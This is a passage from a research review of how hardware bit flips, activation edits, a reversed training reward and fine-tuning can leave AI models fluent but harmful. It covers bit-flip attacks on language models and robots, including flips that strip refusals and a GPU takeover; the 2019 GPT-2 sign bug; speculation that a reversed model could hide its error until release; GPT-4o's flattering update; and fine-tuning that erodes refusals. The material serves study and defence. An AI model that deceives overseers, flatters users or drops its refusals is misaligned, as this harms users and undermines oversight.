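The second study, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), defeated error correction. The A6000's error correction repairs one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detects two, but it may change a block with three wrong bits to another wrong value without raising an alarm. Lin, Qu and colleagues caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation GPU, compared with 758 in the best earlier GPU attack. With so many flips, some fell in the same block, and the team counted 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three.

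Those counts came from GPUs with error correction off. With it on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to take full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that this takeover worked on all four cards, but the researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the others and the provider did not let them turn it on. They found no flips on the GPUs they tested that had high-bandwidth memory, which is used in server products such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100.

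NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, the company still recommends error correction but no longer treats it as complete protection. It also advises operators to restrict the GPU's access to the computer's main memory, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem.

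### Wrong answers in readable sentences

A collapsed model is easy to notice, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for bit flips that would make a language model's answers wrong but leave them readable. They assumed an attacker who knows all the weights and can flip exactly the bits required, which is much harder than flipping bits that happen to be weak. They tested five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, flipping 50 bits when the weights were 8-bit and 100 when they were 4-bit.

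The table gives results for four of the 8-bit models, before and after the flips. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers to the mathematics problems sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | School mathematics | Trivia | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3% → 12.3% | 66.2% → 10.8% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% → 7.6% | 74.8% → 12.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
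| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 70.9% → 8.9% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 78.5% → 6.2% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

The naturalness scores make the damaged models look more fluent than they were. GPT-4o assigned the scores under instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether an answer was correct or fitted its context. Text with clear grammatical errors, or even no meaning, could earn 60 to 80 points, and every damaged model in the table scored in that range. The intact Llama 3.1 8B did too, which suggests that the scale detects little besides gibberish. The damage at least doubled perplexity in all four models and raised it sixfold in QwQ-32B.

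The printed examples are also less sinister than "wrong answers in natural language" might suggest. Asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged Llama answered Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which is defensible if height is measured from the sea floor. Asked for the boiling point of water, its reply was about hoping for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". Its answer about relativity rambled about the text of some paragraphs. The last two replies are readable but stray from the question.

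The bit flips damaged every skill that Xu and colleagues measured. Scores on reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia all collapsed, which looks like a broad loss of competence. Sandbagging would also lower the scores, and one way to check for it is to see whether the damaged model does worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

### Replies that do not end

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, left the content of the answers alone and made them too long. Longer replies use more computing time, which costs the operator money and slows the service for everyone. The researchers sent 100 everyday requests to each of ten models with 1.5 billion to 16 billion weights and cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens. One to four flips were enough to make at least 90% of the replies reach that limit in every model:

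| Model | Flips | Average length before | Average length after | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 260 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 265 | 2,013 | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 215 | 1,874 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4 | 384 | 2,034 | 99% |

A language model ends its reply by producing a special end token. The flips make that token very unlikely and leave the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. Suppose that, after a complete answer, an intact model gives the end token a probability of 90%, "Also" 6% and "However" 4%. If the flips cut the end token's probability to almost zero, "Also" rises to about 60% and "However" to about 40%. The model continues with a natural connecting word, and the same thing happens the next time it would have stopped.

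This explains why each step can stay fluent, but the whole reply may not make sense, because past the answer's natural end the model is continuing a text that it would rarely have written when intact. Some of the overlong replies revealed the system prompt or other hidden data. A model that cannot stop has to keep producing text, and its instructions are among the few texts available to it, so these leaks need not be deliberate.

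Of the damaged models in this section, these come closest to having an altered aim, since nearly every reply runs up costs as the attacker wanted. A simpler description is that they have lost the ability to end a reply. One could test this by giving the models a tool that costs money each time it runs. Only a model that aimed to waste money would have a reason to use the tool more often.

### Where the coherence comes from

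A person selected all of these flips for a particular result, and that selection accounts for the orderly behavior. The best evidence is a comparison that Xu and colleagues made on the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. They flipped 50 bits each time but changed what they selected the flips for:

| Flips selected for | Mathematics score | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
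| Wrong answers and readable text | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Readable text only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

When the researchers kept the same model and number of flips but stopped selecting for readable text, they got gibberish. So neither the model nor the number of flips can explain why some damaged versions could still write sentences. Researchers have also used chosen bit flips to make language models stop refusing harmful requests.

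Yan and colleagues report a similar experience in *BitHydra*. When they first tried flipping bits throughout a model, the arithmetic often broke down after a few flips, and when it didn't, the model often wrote garbled symbols. They also adapted an earlier attack, which could change weights anywhere, to make replies longer. It made 85% of one model's replies reach the length limit, but it shortened Vicuna's average reply to three tokens.

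These results are weak evidence about accidental bit flips. At eight bits per weight, Llama 3 8B has about 64 billion bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 64 billion chance of hitting a particular one. Other bits may have the same effect, and nobody has counted them, but a memory fault is no more likely to hit them than any other bit.

### The claim of one-bit malice

A different team, Yan and colleagues, claims in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one bit flip can turn a model malicious. The title refers to the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a computer called VIKI takes over Chicago's transportation, energy and security networks. The models that the paper classes as malicious got only about one answer in 20 right, so they lack the competence that makes VIKI dangerous.

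Yan and colleagues also compared flips in different parts of the models' weights, and mean accuracy was no higher than 0.381 for any part. These averages could hide an unusual flip that left a model both hostile and capable, so it would help to see the accuracy and replies for each flip.

How the flips were selected weakens the evidence further. If 1,000 broken models each write an alarming sentence once in every 1,000 replies, and someone reads 100 replies from each, about 95 of the models will produce at least one alarming sentence, even if none has a hostile purpose. Anyone who searches many damaged models for hostile text should therefore expect to find some, such as the sentence about exterminating humans that the paper features.

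### Detecting tampering

The most direct protection is to compare the weights in memory with a clean copy. Xu and colleagues say this is too demanding for models with billions of weights. Occasional checks seem feasible, though, because many language models already read nearly all of their weights to produce a single token. But an attacker could do harm between checks, and checking the weights would miss the altered instruction in *GPUBreach*, so the operator would also have to verify the program code.

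Limiting each weight to its normal range is less reliable against deliberate bit flips than against accidental ones, because an attacker can choose flips that keep the weights within that range. When Yan and colleagues added such limits to the damaged Llama 3 8B, all of its replies still reached the maximum length. In the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the share of replies that did so fell from 99% to 79%.

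Operators can also test a model's behavior. One wrong answer from a model damaged by the *SilentStriker* method looks like an ordinary mistake, but a short test would reveal the damage. On 20 school mathematics problems, the intact Llama 3.1 8B would get about 13 right, and the damaged version one or two. An alarm on reply length would catch the *BitHydra* attack even sooner. Neither check would catch a model whose only change was that it no longer refused harmful requests, so operators would need to include some of those in the test.

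## A maze-solving network whose goal can be moved

Refusal seems partly separable from a chatbot's other abilities, but it is a restraint, not a goal, so this can't show whether a network could get a new goal and keep its skill. That question is easier to study in mazes, where anyone can see where an agent is heading and how well it gets there. In one small network trained to find cheese in mazes, researchers could often send the agent to a different location by changing a single activation.

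### Cheese or the top-right corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later examined how it works. The network has 3.5 million weights. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves an agent up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

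This training rewarded both going to the cheese and going to the top right, which almost always coincided. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead. Competently pursuing an unintended goal in new circumstances is called *goal misgeneralization*. This network was undamaged, so ordinary training can produce an agent that is skilled but pursues the wrong goal.

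Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 test mazes in which the route forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close, so its choice between the two goals was not simply random.

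### A map of the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. A position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. In 11 channels, the researchers saw high values where the cheese was, and when they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

To test whether the network uses the values in these 11 channels to choose its moves, Mini and colleagues ran it in one maze but replaced those values with ones recorded in another. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently affect behavior mainly by carrying the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

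### Moving the goal

The researchers then set one activation in one of these channels to a high value at every step, without modifying the other 32,767 activations at that layer. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues did not measure success by counting arrivals. They took the shortest path from the start to each target square and calculated:

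path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here *n* is the number of steps and each *p* is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at that step. The score is a typical probability per step, so it can be much higher than the chance of completing the path. An agent with a 0.7 probability of moving correctly at each of ten steps has a score of 0.7, but only a 3% chance of walking the whole path without a mistake. (It might still arrive after a wrong turn.)

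In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score across all targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Scores were lower in larger mazes and for targets far from the agent's usual route to the top right. In a test that edited seven of the channels, the average was about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits.

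The closest thing to an arrival rate is a guess by one of the researchers, in the comments on an earlier forum post with the same title by Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023). When a reader asked how often the edits would succeed in the largest mazes, the researcher estimated 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right, but said they had not run the numbers.

### Removing the cheese signal

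To weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese, the researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. It usually headed for the top right instead, so it had lost one goal but could still navigate toward the other.

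Any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect, so the team also added random numbers of similar size to the same activations. According to the forum post, this destroyed the agent's policy and made it "somewhat incoherent". The comparison of chosen and random damage is unusually direct because both changes were about the same size and were made to the same layer of the same network. But the researchers judged the result from plots of the agent's preferred moves and did not measure a failure rate.

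Setting one entire cheese-tracking channel to zero had a milder effect. It slightly weakened the agent's tendency to seek cheese, and the researchers noticed no other change. Ten other channels still carried the cheese's location, which probably explains why the effect was small.

### A goal or a belief

A commenter on the forum post asked why the researchers described the edited channel as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only record a belief about where the cheese is. Some evidence supports the belief interpretation. After the researchers subtracted the cheese vector, the agent often behaved exactly as it did in the same maze with no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the vector signals cheese the network has already detected.

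One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts, in this case a mechanism that draws the agent toward a place and a signal that sets the place. On this view, changing the signal changes the goal. Either way, an observer would see the agent travel competently to the wrong square. But the objection does limit what the experiment can show about altered aims, because the edits gave the agent a new destination or removed an old one, but not a new kind of goal, such as keeping away from cheese.

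### Why the skill can survive

The experiment makes sense if the network does something like this calculation:

next move = route(walls, position, target)

The *route* part holds the skill of getting through a maze and takes the *target* as one of its inputs. If an edit changes only the target, the agent can use the same skill to go somewhere else. An error in the route calculation would disrupt its moves toward every target. So if a network represents its goal separately from its skill, a very small change can, in principle, give it a new goal.

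*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent's activations contained plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and changing those plans changed what it did. A plan is not a goal, but this shows that researchers can redirect at least one agent besides the maze network by changing a representation they have identified.

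Goal and skill are only partly separate in the maze network. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than the edits did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The low scores for distant targets also suggest that the network's skill depends on the destination, perhaps because it rarely needed to go anywhere but the top right during training.

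Closer to the output, the goal and the skill are harder to tell apart. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the same network and found late channels that signal directions such as "go up". When the cheese was in its training region, a high value in the "go up" channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the value was high, and usually missed the cheese.

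The study then set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, so removing part of the network made it better at the goal its trainers intended. But the study chose a channel that signals the agent to go up and a cheese position that usually makes this signal harmful. In mazes where the agent needs to go up, the same change could make it less competent.

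### Could an accident make the same edit?

The 11 cheese-tracking channels contain 2,816 of the layer's 32,768 activations, or 8.6%, so random faults in this layer would hit them fairly often. But to move the goal, a fault would have to keep a high value at one position from step to step. A one-step error affects only one move, because this network has no memory. A damaged weight lasts longer, but networks of this type apply the same weights at every position in the grid, so the damage would disturb the whole map of the maze instead of marking one square.

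A memory cell stuck at 1 is more like the researchers' edit. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) simulated such lasting faults in the activations of a network that flies a drone. The faults ruined the flights because they corrupted every action. But the study damaged a set proportion of bits, so it doesn't rule out a single stuck cell occasionally redirecting an agent.

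In a simpler task, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal square without falling into a trap. A fault that lasted one step barely changed the agent's success rate, because it could correct a wrong move with later ones. Faults that stayed in memory for the whole run did much more harm.

### Random errors in drones and robots

Low voltage saves power but can leave some of a chip's memory bits persistently wrong. Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, simulated this in a drone that had to reach a destination without hitting anything. They tested 500 patterns of faulty bits in each condition, on a network with standard training and on one that they had trained with simulated errors:

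| Share of bits that were wrong | Flights that succeeded, standard training | Flights that succeeded, training with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

With 8-bit weights, a bit error rate of 1% puts at least one wrong bit in about one weight in 13. The standard drone still completed a third of its flights at that rate, so its performance clearly degraded gracefully. The researchers attribute the failures to wrong actions that led the drone into obstacles, and they also describe detours. They report nothing to suggest that the drone was heading for a different destination. The success rate can't rule that out, though, because a flight to the wrong destination also counts as a failure. Plotting where the failed flights ended would help, since a drone with a new destination should keep heading for the same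 place.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can tolerate many random bit flips in their networks' weights but fail after a few chosen ones. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The last row of the table is from their test on a real robot arm, where they set the network's weights to the values that bit flips would have produced.

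| Task | Success when undamaged | After random flips | After chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, first network | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
| Simulated arm, second network | 93% | 97% (300 flips) | 0% (300 flips) |
| Simulated robot moving objects | 58% | 42% (300 flips) | 0% (10 flips) |
| Real arm placing a block in a bowl | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 (100 flips) | 0 of 20 (100 flips) |

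The apparent harm from random flips in the third row could be chance, because each condition had only 24 trials. In the first row, the three chosen flips made each movement only modestly wrong, but the errors accumulated over about 200 steps until the robot failed.

These chosen flips made the robot fail without giving it a new goal. A more precise attack came closer to changing what the robot did while preserving part of its skill. Three flips reversed the command to open or close the gripper on 99% of steps and left the arm's motion almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues tested this only on recorded observations, so they don't know what the robot would have done in a full task. It would probably have dropped things, because its gripper would have opened when it should have closed.

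They also tried to make a robot behave normally except when a checkerboard pattern was in view, but its success without the pattern fell to zero as well. Choosing the damage for its effect is evidently not enough to produce a competent agent that behaves differently. The maze researchers had the advantage of a signal that already represented the goal's location.

### When planning and acting are separate

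Some agents are built with separate parts for goals and skills. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies one that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. A language model, the planner, divides a task into steps such as "mine logs". A smaller network, the controller, then carries out each step, often through hundreds of actions.

The researchers injected random arithmetic errors into the planner and the controller separately. The agent's success rate plunged when about one bit in 50 million was wrong in the planner's calculations, while the controller tolerated errors until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong. The controller can often correct a mistake because it chooses a new action at every moment, and several different actions may be acceptable. It was more vulnerable when the task required exact actions. Errors while the agent searched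 for a tree mostly sent it slightly off course, but errors while it chopped the tree could prevent it from finishing.

A planner mistake lasts longer, because the agent may follow one instruction for 600 actions before it requests another. At higher error rates, the planner wrote irrelevant text or nonsense, which gave the controller nothing useful to do. But Xie and colleagues note that a single misleading instruction can cause a long run of wrong actions. If a fault changed "mine logs" to "mine stone", an undamaged controller could mine stone competently.

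If random errors made the planner write sensible instructions for the wrong task, that would look more like an altered aim than any other accident in these studies. But there is no reason to expect random errors to keep producing instructions that serve the same end. The researchers measured success rates and the number of actions taken, not how often the planner made this kind of mistake.

Faults can also occur while an agent is still learning. When Wan, Anwar and colleagues flipped bits partway through training in the grid task, the network's rewards dropped sharply, but it recovered after several more rounds of practice. Further training could repair the damage because the reward still favored reaching the right square. Some lasting faults, however, especially bits stuck at 1, prevented the network from learning the task at all.

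## A training run with its reward reversed

The grid network could recover because its reward was still correct. In 2019, a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed a language model's reward but left its network undamaged. Training then produced a fluent model that responded to any prompt with sexually explicit text.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave short excerpts from books to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, and had it write the next 24 tokens. In one task, paid labelers saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to rate continuations. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its continuations got higher ratings.

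OpenAI told the labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it. While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

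### A rating and a penalty

Reversing a reward would normally have produced gibberish, according to Ziegler and colleagues. The reason it didn't lies in the quantity that training was meant to increase:

R = r − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here r is the reward model's rating of a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. β sets the strength of the second term, called the *KL penalty*. If the model in training writes something much more often than the original did, the ratio π/ρ is large and the penalty cancels some of the rating. The original model had learned from human writing and gave gibberish a tiny probability, so a model that often wrote gibberish would receive a large penalty.

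Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to produce text that a program would rate as positive. The model answered every prompt with strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% positive. So a reward with the correct sign can also lead to incoherence if nothing keeps the text natural. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the penalty as still common, partly because it preserves fluency.

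The penalty still allows large changes in subject matter. In the normal version of the happy-text task, the researchers adjusted β until the logarithm of the ratio averaged 10. A typical continuation was then about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the original, but this is a factor of only about 1.5 for each of the 24 tokens. Each word can therefore remain plausible even when the original model would rarely have written the whole passage.

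### Which signs give fluent text

The rating and the penalty can each have the right or the wrong sign:

| Sign of the rating | Sign of the penalty | What training favors | Expected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | High ratings, close to the original model | Fluent and happy |
| Reversed | Correct | Low ratings, close to the original model | Fluent and offensive |
| Correct | Reversed | High ratings, far from the original model | Gibberish |
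| Reversed | Reversed | Low ratings, far from the original model | Gibberish |

OpenAI's model matches the second row of the table. That seems to conflict with the paper, which says the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Most likely, "the reward" meant the whole of R. Reversing all of R gives −r + β × log(π ÷ ρ), the last row, which fits the paper's remark that such a mistake usually produces incoherent text. If the bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the penalty changed sign twice and ended up correct, while the rating changed sign once. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't show the faulty code, but it fits both the paper's description of the bug and the outcome.

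A small calculation shows how the second row works. For a fixed β, Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible model as one that multiplies each continuation's original probability by e^(r ÷ β) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the rating reversed, the multiplier becomes e^(−r ÷ β). Suppose that β is 0.5 and the original model chooses between two sentences:

| Sentence | Rating | Original model | Correct training | Rating reversed |
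|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He thanked her warmly." | +1 | 90% | 99.8% | 14% |
| "He called her an idiot." | −1 | 10% | 0.2% | 86% |

In the last column, the insult's share is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the friendly sentence's share is divided by the same number. The share of a string of gibberish rated −1 would also be multiplied by 7.4. But if the original model gave it a probability of one in a trillion, it would still be about 100 billion times less likely than the insult.

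Reversing the penalty turns this disadvantage into a bonus. A model that always wrote the gibberish would earn 0.5 × log(1 trillion), or about 13.8, because the gibberish is so improbable. The two ratings differ by only 2, so gibberish scores higher whichever sign the rating has. A memory fault that flipped the sign bit of β should therefore produce nonsense rather than a model optimized for bad ratings.

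The reversed model in the example still writes the friendly sentence 14% of the time. Training with a penalty of this kind never reduces a probability to zero. OpenAI's model wrote only, or almost only, explicit text, which suggests that the differences in rating were large compared with β.

### Competence built around the wrong target

Flipping the sign of one weight in a finished model usually has no noticeable effect, and the rare flips that do serious harm tend to disrupt the model's language along with its choices. The 2019 bug was in the training program. It gave the optimizer the wrong objective, but the optimizer still worked and kept adjusting all the weights together. When an adjustment made the text less natural, the penalty lowered the score, and later adjustments could correct the problem.

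A reversed rating also carries as much information as a correct one, because it ranks the same continuations in the opposite order. The reversal pushed the weights in a consistent direction throughout the run, whereas random rating errors would have pushed them in different directions at different steps. This is why a small mistake in the code could have such an orderly effect.

The labelers may have made the problem worse by rejecting explicit text. OpenAI suggested that letting any labeler halt training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented the accident. This implies that labelers saw the model's output during the run. If the program was also retraining the reward model on their choices, as it did in some of the experiments, each rejection helped the reward model recognize explicit text, and the reversed objective rewarded such text more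 reliably.

This is the clearest example of an altered aim among the accidents considered so far. The model wrote natural text, nobody had asked it for anything explicit, and its output consistently served an aim opposed to the one its developers intended. The evidence is thin, though. OpenAI published no samples from the faulty run and no test of the model's other abilities, and 24 tokens is a short stretch for judging fluency. The model may also have learned to write explicit text without any broader tendency to seek low ratings. Testing it in a setting where explicit text was impossible would help to settle this, because a model with the broader aim should have turned to gloomy or insulting text instead.

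### The sign-flip argument

Writers on AI risk had worried about reversed goals before the accident. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that contains an exact description of human values, V. A design that maximizes V differs from one that maximizes −V only by a sign. If a cosmic ray flipped that sign, the system would pursue whatever people value least.

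Yudkowsky calls an outcome *hyperexistential* if it is worse than quickly killing everyone. An AGI with some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might kill people for their raw materials, but it would have no reason to torment them. To aim at tormenting people, a system needs information about what they dread, which a complete description of human values would supply. On this argument, a more accurate description of human values makes a reversal worse.

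An essay on near misses in AI alignment, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes the cosmic-ray error as a toy example, which error-correcting memory could prevent. It describes human sign errors as slightly more worrying. In its example from the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide called a fake Google alert sent to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A gibberish reply would have done no harm, but this one was dangerous because everything in it except one detail made sense.

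The GPT-2 accident supports part of this argument. The labelers' instructions marked explicit text as something to avoid, so the reward model learned to rate it low, and reversing the reward made it the target. The accident also shows that a programming error can leave the rest of a training system working well enough to train the model toward that target.

But the accident doesn't show that a bit flip could reverse the goal of a finished model. Yudkowsky's example assumes that the AGI stores its goal explicitly and uses it to choose actions. GPT-2 does not use its reward model when it writes, so reversing the reward after training would change nothing until someone trained the model again. Researchers could redirect the maze network by changing a signal inside it, but that signal held only a location, not a ranking of outcomes that could be reversed.

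### Would anyone notice in time?

In 2020, Anirandis, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* whether the GPT-2 accident made Yudkowsky's scenario more realistic. One commenter replied that developers would see the problem and turn the system off, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. The commenter estimated a chance of under one in a million that a system starting with no knowledge and training on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter thought that by far the most likely result was that it would fail to learn at all, and had seen this happen many times after making the same mistake.

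That experience is relevant to systems trained from scratch, but GPT-2 already knew how to write before the reversed training began, and the penalty preserved that skill. Chatbot developers still pretrain models before applying reinforcement learning. The commenter accepted that a sign error could be dangerous in a system that is already very capable when someone "slots in" a goal, but seriously doubted that developers would build AGI that way. Today's training lies somewhere between training from scratch and slotting in a goal, because the abilities come first but the later training changes behavior gradually, which gives developers time to examine it.

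Another participant first estimated roughly one in 3,000 and lowered that about tenfold after reading the reply, but still worried that an important system might learn faster than expected or that the people in charge might be negligent. Neither estimate is based on data about how often such errors occur or how long they last, so the gap between them mostly reflects different assumptions about how developers will build AGI.

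Anirandis also suggested that a reversed system might hide the error by behaving well until its release. Someone replied that a system needs time to learn how to deceive, and a reversal early in training would be obvious before then. This argument is persuasive for GPT-2, which showed its new behavior at once, but less reassuring for a reversal late in the training of a model that can already deceive.

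Other objections concern how much else would have to go right. One commenter argued that the worst outcome requires a nearly perfect description of human values, a highly capable optimizer, and only one error. When Anirandis answered that this had happened with GPT-2, the commenter replied, correctly, that its output was nowhere near maximally bad. OpenAI's phrase makes sense only relative to the labelers' ratings of short passages of fiction, and explicit fiction is far from the worst thing people can imagine. In the copy of the discussion on LessWrong, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, another reply doubted that anyone would train one network to run the world and give it control of the economy. If many systems share control, reversing the reward of one of them would do less damage.

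### Goals that survive a reversal

Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the AGI's goal, U = V + W, where W ranks some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters written on paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign of U flipped, the system would fill the universe with pieces of paper rather than with suffering. He rejected this version because an AGI able to redesign itself would have a reason to delete W, since the event is a threat only because W ranks it as bad. Anirandis noted that the decoy would also fail if an error reversed only V.

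Anirandis also quoted a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Let U score outcomes from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1. The system then maximizes X × U. Its best option is a perfect outcome with X at 1, for a score of 1. If an error makes it minimize the product, its best option is still a perfect outcome, but with X at −1, for a score of −1. The trick would fail if the error reversed U itself, so that the worst outcome scored 1 and the best scored 0.

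Yudkowsky himself preferred an early AGI that does limited tasks and never contains a full description of human values, especially of fates worse than death. Human labelers could give every outcome as bad as death or worse the same label, so reversing the goal would not identify the worst of them. Readers of Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk* objected that people's likes and dislikes are hard to learn separately, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. One also pointed out that such a system would be indifferent if it had to choose between a catastrophe and a much worse one.

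Like the single label, the OpenAI labelers' instructions grouped different bad outcomes together, placing explicit and other offensive text at the bottom of the scale. Reversed training still settled on explicit text. A shared label can keep a system from learning which bad outcome is worst, but it doesn't prevent the system from producing one of them.

Simpler checks would have caught the 2019 bug, such as reading a few continuations during the run or graphing the unreversed ratings, which were falling. A graph of the faulty total might have looked healthy, because training was increasing that total.

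A partly misdirected reward is harder to spot. In a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company released the update.

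## Fine-tuning that turns a fluent model harmful

OpenAI's reversed reward was a single accident, but fine-tuning offers much more evidence about training that leaves a model fluent but harmful. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model and a set of requests, each paired with a reply. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. The procedure does not protect anything else the model has learned.

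Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless examples may make it stop refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on narrow bad examples, such as faulty code, may make it start giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a low-rank table to each table of weights. For a table with 5,120 rows and columns, an addition of rank 32 has about 328,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in the table itself. The rank limits how complicated the change can be but not how large, and the addition can still alter every weight in the table.

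### Refusals that wear away

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers also made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect was smaller. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

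In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The judges had a separate label for incoherent text, so gibberish did not count as compliance.

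The type of data mattered a great deal. The table covers seven of the models, each fine-tuned three times with LoRA on each collection.

| Training data | Versions in which compliance rose by ten points or more |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 |
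| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K cases were versions of OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K substantially harmed its safety, but in the larger study, fine-tuning on GSM8K had little effect on that model. Differences in training or scoring could explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part, because repeating the same fine-tuning with different random choices changed compliance by up to 26 points.

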